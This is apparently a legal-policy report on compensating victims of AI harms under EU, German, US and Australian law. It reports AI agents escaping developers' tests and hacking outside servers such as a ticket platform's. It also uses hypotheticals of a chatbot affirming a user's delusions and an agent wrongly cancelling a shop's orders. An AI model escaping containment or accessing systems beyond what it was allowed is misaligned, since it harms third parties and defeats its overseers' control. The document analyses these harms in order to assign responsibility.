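EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so the same firm would have a better claim if it were in Lyon. The stricter rule exists because a single cut cable or software failure can cost thousands of businesses money, and without a limit one careless act could create debts that no company could pay or insure. That reason is weaker for Kessler, because the agent entered its server directly and the developer, at least, knows how many firms were hacked.

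German law offers two ways around the rule. Courts protect an established business against intrusions aimed at it, but an intrusion by an agent that came across Kessler's server while looking for something else hardly qualifies. A victim can also sue when someone breaches a statute meant to protect people in its position. The hacking offence is such a statute, but it again requires intent. The EU's new product liability rules would not help either, because they compensate individuals, not companies.

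### The victim's own duties

Kessler has no contract with the developer. The developer may have promised its testing partner that it would keep the tests secure, but someone outside that agreement generally cannot enforce the promise. Kessler has contracts with theatres, which may want refunds for the eight days, so contract law could add to its losses.

Under the GDPR, Kessler must also report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put its customers at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the customers too. It has to do this without knowing who the intruder was or what the intruder copied. As eWeek points out, a hacked platform sees only the activity on its own systems, while the agent's operator holds the fuller record. Kessler may also have to defend itself against claims for damages. In a 2023 case about a hack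 of Bulgaria's tax agency, the CJEU held that a hacked organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data may be misused can count as damage.

The developer might have GDPR duties of its own, because customers' data may now be in its test records. But the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Accidentally copying data during a test in California fits neither description well.

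### Lawsuits by parties the agents did not hack

Others have sued in the meantime. LASST's founder told WIRED that it filed its case in September because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires claimants to show an injury of their own. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public on the attack. This argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim by a doctors' association in 2023. The suit seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access but no damages. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

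California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. He does not have to show an injury to the state. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though the court might count many more. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

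Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to Johnson, received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get a full list of incidents, Kessler has little chance of getting one by letter. An injunction could protect organisations that the agents have not yet reached, but it would not compensate Kessler for the eight days.

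### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models' security and report serious incidents. The act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but that description fits a commercial lab's main models poorly. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

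Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. The act's definitions support him. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it to others, and an escaped agent has not been supplied to anyone. Real-world testing means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well either.

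A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but the act's text does not make enforcement depend on whether a model affects the market.

The Commission has a better argument from the wording of the risk duty, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also covers only testing before release. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which Chamberlain Hrdlicka describes as newly released, and an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption did not apply and OpenAI owed the duties for that model. The prototype was never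 on the market, so the duties may not have applied to it at all. The outcome could then depend on which model did what. The same question arises for two of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. The third was an internal model.

The CJEU might also read the act broadly, as it did in SCHUFA to stop companies from splitting a decision between them so that neither owed an explanation. But a duty to explain is easier to extend than a penalty, because EU law requires that companies be able to foresee which conduct will lead to a fine.

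There is also a policy argument for a wide exemption. Developers can only learn what a model can do by testing it, and the act itself requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Fines for accidents in tests could lead developers to test or disclose less. But the act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent advisers, warned the Commission in October that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

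### The Commission's investigations and what a fine would do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the first requests for information in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. According to Euronews, the AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

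Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked for more detail on whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

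The AI Act has one clear advantage over the hacking offences: the Commission can fine a provider for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. It can do so whether the victim's loss was physical or financial. If Kessler's developer had an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, as much as 1,500 claims like Kessler's. A developer that faced only a few such claims might find it cheaper to pay them than to spend €20 million a year on better containment, but the prospect of a fine that large could change its decision.

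The fine would go into the EU's budget, and Kessler would receive nothing. Kessler could not start the process with a formal complaint to the AI Office, because the act gives that right to companies that build products on a model, not to other people the model harms. A published decision could still help Kessler by establishing facts from the developer's files. In competition law, a Commission decision that a company broke the rules binds national courts when victims sue for damages. The AI Act has no such provision, and Kessler would first have to persuade a German court that the act's risk duties exist to protect a ticket seller's income.

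Kessler may do better by asking the developer to pay voluntarily. For a company of that size, €200,000 is a small price for avoiding a public dispute, whereas a victim of an anonymous gang would have nobody to ask. The legal gap may therefore matter little while such incidents are few and developers care about their reputation. But Kessler would negotiate from a weak position, because the developer has no duty to offer anything and its lawyers can estimate what a lawsuit is worth. If Kessler's lawyer gives a lawsuit a 10% chance of recovering the full amount, the claim is worth €20,000 on average, which is probably less than the cost of bringing it.

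## The European Union's AI and liability laws, tested on four harms

The AI Act offered Kessler no compensation, but the European Commission meant it to work alongside two other laws. The Commission proposed all three in 2021 and 2022. The AI Act would make AI systems safer before anyone came to harm. A revised Product Liability Directive would compensate people injured by defective products, including defective software. An AI Liability Directive would help victims prove other claims in national courts. The first two passed, but the Commission withdrew the third in 2025.

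Four invented people can test what is left. All of them live in Germany and come to harm in the spring of 2027.

- Lena, a 19-year-old student, talks every night to a companion chatbot, which agrees with her that the neighbours are spying on her. She spends two months in hospital with psychosis.
- Ruth, from the opening example, applies for her disability benefit in Germany. An official asks a language model whether to refuse, follows its mistaken advice, and she loses her flat.
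- Danuta, a 52-year-old bookkeeper, applies for a job. Software that marks down people who graduated long ago ranks her 340th of 500 applicants, and the manager reads only the first 20 applications.
- Jonas, a florist, subscribes to an AI agent that runs his online shop. In the week before Mother's Day it misreads a message from a supplier, cancels 600 orders and closes his payment account. He loses €18,000 in profit.

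### A complaint and an explanation

The AI Act gives affected people two rights. The first, under Article 85, lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the act complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the act does not require it to decide the complaint. This right is weaker than the right to complain under the GDPR, where a court can fully review the authority's decision.

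Article 86 is more useful. It covers high-risk AI systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and access to benefits. When a deployer uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human really made the decision. But the explanation covers only that person's case and comes from the deployer, which may know little about how the model works.

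Neither right leads to compensation for the person harmed. The act's fines don't either, as Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, points out in Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems have also moved. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law appeared nine days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

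- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The delay covers the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them. It may also have left Article 86 without effect for now. That article is outside the delayed part of the act, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rule that defines a high-risk system is in the delayed part, so Danuta's employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

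### Software as a product

Like the American rules, the EU's old product liability rules from 1985 did not require proof of carelessness, but they left room to argue that software was not a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and counts the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

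Lena's first difficulty is that information is still not a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian woman followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her foot for two to five hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The columnist had meant minutes. The CJEU held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue the same about its replies, but the comparison is weak because a newspaper prints words that somebody wrote beforehand, while a chatbot's software produces the words as it runs. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm. But no court has yet applied this principle to a conversation.

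Lena could sue the company that made the app, a company that put its own brand on it, or, if the model inside the app caused the defect, the company whose model it is. Each can be liable for the whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. No contract can reduce what these companies owe her. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

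The directive compensates only individuals, and only for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the product itself and property that the owner uses only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

If one of these occurs, the victim can also recover resulting losses such as missed wages. The directive excludes financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy when they occur on their own. Lena's illness therefore counts, but Ruth's eviction, Danuta's lost job and Jonas's lost profit do not. Jonas could not claim for his order records even if the agent had wiped them, because he used them for work.

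### Evidence and presumptions

Lena must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the company has the training records, the safety tests and the complaints from other users. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form she can understand. The company can ask the court to protect its trade secrets.

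The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions applies:

1. The company fails to disclose evidence that it must disclose.
2. The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. The product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" of proof despite the disclosure needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

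The last rule could decide Lena's case. Suppose the experts put the chance that the chatbot caused her psychosis at 60%. A German judge normally has to be almost certain, so an ordinary claim would fail on that evidence. Under the directive, 60% might be enough, though the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. The company could still point to earlier episodes of illness.

Because of the second presumption, the delay to the AI Act also affects other laws. A breach of the act's safety duties for high-risk systems could establish a defect, but only once those duties apply.

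The company can also avoid liability if it never put the product on the market, which would cover an internal prototype that escaped from a test, or if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It cannot argue that the defect appeared only after release if the defect came from software it still controlled, including updates.

A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product went on the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. If the company is insolvent, as Character Technologies is, the directive allows a member state to set up a compensation scheme but does not require it.

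### When and where the new rules apply

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date since corrected by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. It can be hard to determine when an online service reached the market. Suppose Lena's chatbot launched in 2024 and the company replaced its model in January 2027. The new rules would cover the replacement if it was a "substantial modification". That normally means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the first risk assessment did not foresee and that changes or increases the danger. A company that wrote "we will regularly upgrade the model" in its first assessment could argue that it had foreseen the change.

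A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), so at least four states have adopted the rules. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

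If Lena lived in Austria, she could not rely on the directive against the company, because a directive binds states and not private parties. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed. If that failed, she could bring a second lawsuit, against Austria, for the loss the delay had caused her, under a rule the CJEU laid down in *Francovich* (1991).

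The national versions also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let companies argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier to show excessive difficulties. The directive does not clearly allow countries to make this easier, so a court may have to rule on it.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

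The AI Liability Directive would have covered much of what product liability leaves out. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, such as negligence claims. It would have given claimants two tools without creating new grounds for liability.

Under the first, disclosure, a person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could ask the provider or deployer for evidence about it. If they refused, a court could order them to produce it. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.

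The second tool concerned causation. A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output if three things were true:

1. The defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

Danuta's case shows why this mattered. In 2022 the Commission itself gave the example of someone who suffered discrimination in a recruitment process that used AI. Suppose the software's provider never tested how it treated older applicants. Danuta would still have had to show that the provider had a duty to test and that she didn't get the job because of the ranking, but not how the missing test led to her place in the ranking.

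Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told them that national governments had been very reluctant and that the Commission had expected no agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover parts of the problem. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, considers the AI Act a full rulebook and wants Europe to regulate less. The proposal would also have left each country's definitions of fault and damage unchanged, so companies would still have faced 27 different liability laws, a weakness that its supporters conceded less often.

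On the other side, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes her comparison with a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone holds the manufacturer liable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

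The charger example supports the new Product Liability Directive better than it supports the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission dropped. The new directive treats software that burns down a house like a charger that does the same. It would not make the manufacturer of either one liable if the product merely failed and cost a shop a day's sales.

Síkela's account of the politics is hard to dispute, since a proposal that governments will not adopt protects nobody. His claim that other laws cover these harms is right for Lena, who now has similar tools under product liability law, but wrong for Danuta, because those tools do not extend to discrimination. The withdrawn directive would have done little for Jonas, whose main problem is his contract.

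### Data protection claims and collective actions

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by an organisation's breach of the regulation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. A man it had linked to a particular party felt exposed and asked for €1,000. The CJEU held that a claimant must prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any level of seriousness. In another case that year, the court held that the organisation must prove that it was not at fault.

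This route is promising for Danuta. If the ranking in effect decided who had a chance, it was probably an automated decision under Article 22, and she might win without proving discrimination. To recover lost wages, however, she would have to show that she would have got the job under a lawful procedure, which is hard for someone ranked 340th. She could also claim for distress, but the award might be small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for people who lost control of their data in a Facebook leak.

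Few people sue for €100, even when a million people have the same claim. A 2020 directive on representative actions requires every member state to let approved consumer organisations sue a business on behalf of many people, both to stop a practice and to get compensation. It covers breaches of the GDPR, the AI Act and the product liability rules. An organisation could therefore ask a court to make the chatbot company change its app, which Lena's own claim for damages would not do.

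These actions protect consumers against businesses. Jonas is a business, Ruth's opponent is a public agency, and Danuta is applying for work, so the actions cover none of them. The GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to bring a data protection case for them, which could help Ruth and Danuta, but whether the organisation can claim compensation depends on national law.

National rules narrow collective actions further. In Germany, an action for compensation must plausibly affect at least 50 consumers with essentially similar claims. Claims over a data leak meet this test much more easily than claims for psychiatric injuries, which have different causes in different people. A German court must also reject the case if an outside funder would receive more than 10% of the proceeds. Omni Bridgeway, the funder in the Robodebt case, asked for 15%.

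### The four harms compared

The table shows each person's most promising claim and the link in the remedy chain most likely to break.

| Harm | Claimant | Defendant | What the claimant must prove | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens a psychosis | Lena | The app's provider, or its representative in the EU | A diagnosed illness, and that a defect and its role in the illness are likely | A wrong in law, if a court treats the chatbot's replies as mere information |
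| A model's advice leads to a wrongful refusal of benefits | Ruth | The benefits agency | For the arrears, that she qualified; for the flat, that the official was at fault | Time: failing to appeal can cost her the claim for the flat |
| A biased ranking costs an applicant a job | Danuta | The employer | Facts that suggest age discrimination | Noticing: she cannot see how the software ranked other people |
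| An agent's error closes a shop | Jonas | The company that sold the agent | A breach of contract and his lost profit | Liability, if the contract puts such losses on the customer |

Ruth does better in Germany than in the imaginary country. German social law lets her reopen a wrong refusal after the deadline and claim up to four years of arrears. The state must also pay for losses its officials negligently cause, which could include the loss of her flat, unless she carelessly failed to appeal in time. Her best answer to that objection is that the refusal letter gave her no reason to suspect a mistake. If officials almost always follow the model, she can also argue that the agency made an unlawful automated decision and claim under the GDPR, but the records that would prove this belong to the agency.

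Unlike Kessler, Jonas has a contract with the company whose agent did the damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and that the new directive will not change this. Jonas's contract might limit compensation to one monthly fee of €49. The EU's rules against unfair contract terms would not help him, since they protect only consumers.

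### Whether national law fills the gaps

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that EU law was never meant to cover everything. National courts have adapted negligence and contract law to railways, electricity and medicines, and can adapt it to AI.

In the 1960s a farmer in Germany had his chickens vaccinated against fowl pest, and more than 4,000 died because the vaccine was contaminated. He could not know what had gone wrong in the factory. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the manufacturer had to prove that it had not been at fault. No legislation required this ruling, and it protected a business owner, whom the EU's product liability rules would not help.

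The reply also applies to Jonas. German courts review standard terms between businesses and usually strike out a clause that leaves a customer with almost nothing after the seller breaks a central duty, so he has a fair chance of recovering his €18,000. In a country where judges enforce business contracts as written, the same florist might get €49. Kessler's prospects varied in the same way between Leipzig and Lyon.

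For cases like Danuta's, the courts have already done much of what the defenders expect. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU ruled that if a worker showed that women earned less than men on average under a pay system nobody could understand, the employer had to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, asked a German company that had twice rejected her without an interview whether it had hired someone else. The CJEU held that she had no right to know, but that a court could take the company's refusal to answer into account.

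Danuta could use both rulings, but only if she suspected the software. The workers in the pay case could compare average wages, whereas a rejected applicant knows only her own result. Even if she won, German law would limit her compensation to three months' salary unless she could show that she would have been hired in a fair procedure.

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch argues for narrow safeguards, such as good documentation, that build on established areas of law instead of replacing them. This fits Danuta's problem well, since a judge who can shift the burden of proof still needs records to examine. From December 2027 the AI Act will require employers that use high-risk software to tell applicants about it and to keep its logs for at least six months. That would be long enough for an applicant who became suspicious at once, but Ruth took eleven months to learn about the rule that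 had cost her the benefit. If a job applicant took that long, the employer could lawfully have deleted the logs.

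## Proposals for making sure that someone can always act

Most reform proposals fix one link of the remedy chain, so they help only people for whom the other links hold. Danuta, the bookkeeper, may have a claim but has no reason to suspect it, so a letter telling her that software had ranked her application would help. Kessler, the hacked ticket seller, received a similar letter and still found no law under which it was likely to be compensated for its eight days offline. Governments have tried most of these proposals somewhere, often in other fields, and the results give a rough idea of what each would achieve and cost.

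### Telling people that software was involved

California passed a law in 2002 requiring organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data, and by 2018 every American state had a similar one. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues estimated that these laws had cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect was small, probably because a notice helps only people who can act on it, such as by cancelling a card.

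From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations to state in their privacy policies whether a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision. This duty is part of the first of two stages of privacy reform, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The privacy regulator was still working on guidance in June, LSJ reported.

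Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, points out that organisations must disclose that they use automation but need not explain how it works. In 2016 Centrelink could have met this duty with one sentence saying that a program compared people's reported earnings with tax records, without revealing that the program divided a yearly total by 26.

Australian agencies also have a poor record of disclosing automated decisions. In January 2026 the privacy regulator's office published a review of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none had published a policy on its use.

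A notice in the decision letter would help more, because it would arrive while the person can still appeal. Ruth would have had six weeks to ask what the software had counted against her. Carney wants agencies to repeat the notice at each later stage, such as when they tell people about the tribunal, and to word it so that people with little schooling or English can understand it.

Carney goes further for welfare services, proposing that agencies name their automated systems on public websites and give anyone the code on request. If a supplier insists on secrecy, the government should build its own system. The usual objection, that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection, is fair for the indicators in a fraud score, but publishing the averaging formula would not have helped anyone cheat. Carney accepts that areas such as customs may need a more nuanced rule.

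More notices will also lead to more complaints. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If notices triple the number of complaints and the tribunal's staff stays the same, everyone waits longer, including people whose complaints have nothing to do with software.

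### Letting someone else bring the claim

Illinois and Texas both restrict the collection of fingerprints and face scans, but they differ in who can enforce the law. In Illinois, anyone whose data a company collected unlawfully can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose, and doesn't have to prove a loss. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue. Facebook users in Illinois won a $650 million settlement in 2021, and about 1.6 million of them claimed payments of several hundred dollars each. The Texas law had existed for more than a decade before an attorney general first used it, against Facebook's owner Meta in 2022. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion, which went to the state rather than to users.

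Penalties under the Illinois design can far exceed the harm a company did. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each fingerprint scan counted as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe $17 billion. The next year, legislators limited the law to one award per person.

For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (2025), Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 litigators, advocates and scholars in Australia about suing over automated decisions. Almost all saw some role for such lawsuits, and the litigators were the most enthusiastic. Kate Bower, then at the consumer group CHOICE, called litigation "the last stop" when other forms of advocacy fail. The law professor David Lindsay objected that it always comes after the harm, and the legal scholar Vicki Sentas warned that it can cement an injustice.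 Fraser and Stardust found their interviewees through their own networks and by recommendation. The interviews are a good guide to what experienced people think would help, but they do not measure how often lawsuits succeed.

The main obstacles to suing are money and standing, the legal right to bring a case. In Australia the losing side may have to pay the winner's legal costs, which can ruin a welfare recipient or a small charity. Parliament largely removed that risk in 2024 for people who sue under federal discrimination law, and could do the same for claims about automated decisions. Fraser and Stardust also call for better funding of public-interest cases and for networks where lawyers can share what they learn. A regulator can sometimes avoid these obstacles. Australia's consumer regulator sued the travel site Trivago over misleading claims about its ranking algorithm, and in 2022 a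 court fined the company A$44.7 million.

A claimant may also need a decision to challenge. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to cancel the interest on a tax debt. Two of the three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Under an older High Court ruling, most steps leading to a final decision do not count as decisions either. Carney would allow appeals against the tool that assigns unemployed people to different levels of support, since the assignment affects whether they can meet the conditions for their payments. Carney would not allow appeals against tools that select people for fraud investigation, which do no more than an investigator does when choosing which file to open. The Hague court, however, thought that a SyRI risk report already had a significant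 effect on the person it named. But a right to appeal against every fraud score could overwhelm a tribunal, and Carney leaves those tools to a regulator.

### Who may enforce the American laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but neither law lets a victim sue for a breach.

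| Law | Who may enforce it | What the defendant may have to pay | Can a victim sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (in force since January 2026) | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, to the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, to the state | No |
| California's companion chatbot law (in force since January 2026) | Anyone injured by a violation | The actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, to the victim | Yes |

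The chatbot law shows that legislators chose to leave victims out of the frontier laws. One reason is that the frontier laws mostly regulate planning and paperwork, and it would be odd to pay strangers because a developer published its safety plan late. Legislators also wanted to avoid liability like White Castle's. Victims can still sue for negligence, and might use a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness.

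But the Texas law shows how long a single official can leave a statute unused. Victims may not even hear of a violation, because California keeps the incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A clause like the one in the chatbot law would not be enough for Kessler unless legislators also made the careless test a legal wrong and covered incidents that cause only financial loss.

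Enforcement by several states could duplicate work, since a developer may have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. President Trump cited a similar concern in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Regulators can avoid much of the duplication by acting together, as two federal agencies and 48 states did in 2019 when they settled with the credit bureau Equifax over a data breach.

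### Making the provider and the deployer both liable

Since October 2024, a British bank has normally had to refund up to £85,000 to a customer whom a fraudster tricked into making a payment. It has five working days to do so, though it can pause that period to gather information. It can then recover half the money from the bank that received the payment. The customer does not have to show that either bank was at fault. In the first three months, banks refunded about 86% of the money lost in the cases covered and closed 84% of the claims within five working days.

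A similar rule for automated decisions would let the victim claim the whole loss from the deployer, which is usually the only company the victim knows. The deployer and the provider would then divide the loss between themselves. EU data protection law and the new product liability rules already work roughly like this for the harms they cover. The gap is in discrimination and purely financial loss, where Danuta and Jonas, the florist, must find the right defendant and prove it was at fault.

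The cost of liability falls on useful services as well as harmful ones. Suppose a provider earns 5 cents for each recommendation its model makes to a benefits agency, and one recommendation in 10,000 causes a loss of €10,000. The expected loss is €1 per recommendation. Even if the provider were liable for only half of that, it would have to charge ten times as much or stop serving benefits agencies.

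Whether that is too much deterrence depends on how well officials would decide without the software. If they made the same mistake once in 5,000 cases, the expected loss would be €2 per decision, and a rule that drove the provider away would leave applicants worse off. The law should hold the agency to the same standard when its staff decide without software. Otherwise it would favour whichever method victims find harder to challenge.

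### Insurance and compensation funds

Joint liability does not help if both companies are insolvent or if the harm is larger than either can pay. Legislators faced this problem decades ago with nuclear power and vaccines. Nuclear laws in many countries make the plant's operator responsible even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, and require the operator to carry insurance. The American vaccine programme pays injured people from a tax on each dose.

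| Scheme | Who pays | Amount paid | How long people waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese nuclear law, after the Fukushima accident of 2011 | The operator, without limit; its insurance for the site was ¥120 billion | More than ¥11 trillion | About six weeks for the first provisional payments to households |
| American nuclear law, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | The operator's insurers | About $71 million, including legal costs | Days for the first evacuation expenses; a court rejected some 2,000 health claims in 1996, 17 years after the accident |
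| American vaccine injury programme, since 1988 | A tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents | Roughly $5 billion to about 12,000 people | About five and a half years on average, according to a 2014 federal audit of claims filed since 1999 |

People got money quickly for losses that one event had plainly caused, such as a hotel bill after an evacuation, but waited years when they had to prove what had caused an illness. To shorten this wait, the vaccine programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. The list does not cover every case, and thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, which the programme's judges rejected, delayed the programme for years.

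A fund for harms caused by AI agents would therefore suit Kessler. The break-in is a single event, the developer admits it, and invoices show the loss. Lena, the student with psychosis, would face the same delays as the vaccine claimants, because nobody can yet list the injuries that chatbots cause. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of €100 billion would raise €100 million a year for the fund, enough to pay 500 claims like Kessler's.

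A flat levy doesn't reward careful companies. A developer with ten escapes a year would pay the same rate as one with none, so the fund would need to set each developer's levy by its record or recover its payments from negligent developers. Insurers set premiums by risk, but they need past claims to estimate that risk well. Compulsory cover can also be much too small. Fukushima's insurance covered about 1% of the final bill, and the Japanese government had to create a body to lend the operator the rest.

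Companies also want something in return for paying into a fund, such as protection from lawsuits. Congress created the vaccine programme in 1986 after lawsuits had driven most makers of whooping cough vaccine out of the American market. People must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all. That bargain made sense for products that doctors want nearly every child to have, but there is less reason to offer it to makers of companion chatbots.

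A narrower fund would pay only when the liable company cannot. British motor insurers have jointly compensated people hit by uninsured drivers since 1946. A similar fund could have paid families with claims against Character.AI if the company could not, without replacing their right to sue Google or the founders. The Dutch recovery scheme for childcare benefits shows the risk of going further. Its fixed payments reached most victims fairly easily, but assessing larger losses created long queues.

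### One regulator or several

Under EU data protection law, a company that operates across borders deals mainly with one lead regulator, in the country of its main European office. For many of the largest American technology companies, that country is Ireland. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The authority fined Facebook's owner €1.2 billion over such transfers in May 2023. Two references to the EU's top court caused part of the delay. The Irish authority had not planned to impose a fine, and did so only because the other European authorities overruled it.

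Both sides can cite this case. Everyone knew whose job it was to act, which prevents regulators from waiting for each other, the problem Buzbee described. But a single regulator would not have fined the company. The other authorities' power to overrule it corrected that, as the backups Landau argued for would.

Suppose again that four regulators each independently miss 30% of harms. If all four investigate the same 10,000 harms, they carry out 40,000 investigations. If they work in turn, each taking up only what the last one missed, they carry out 10,000 + 3,000 + 900 + 270 = 14,170 investigations and miss the same number of harms. Passing cases on therefore takes about a third as many investigations as full duplication, but it is slower. If each body takes six months, the last victims wait two years.

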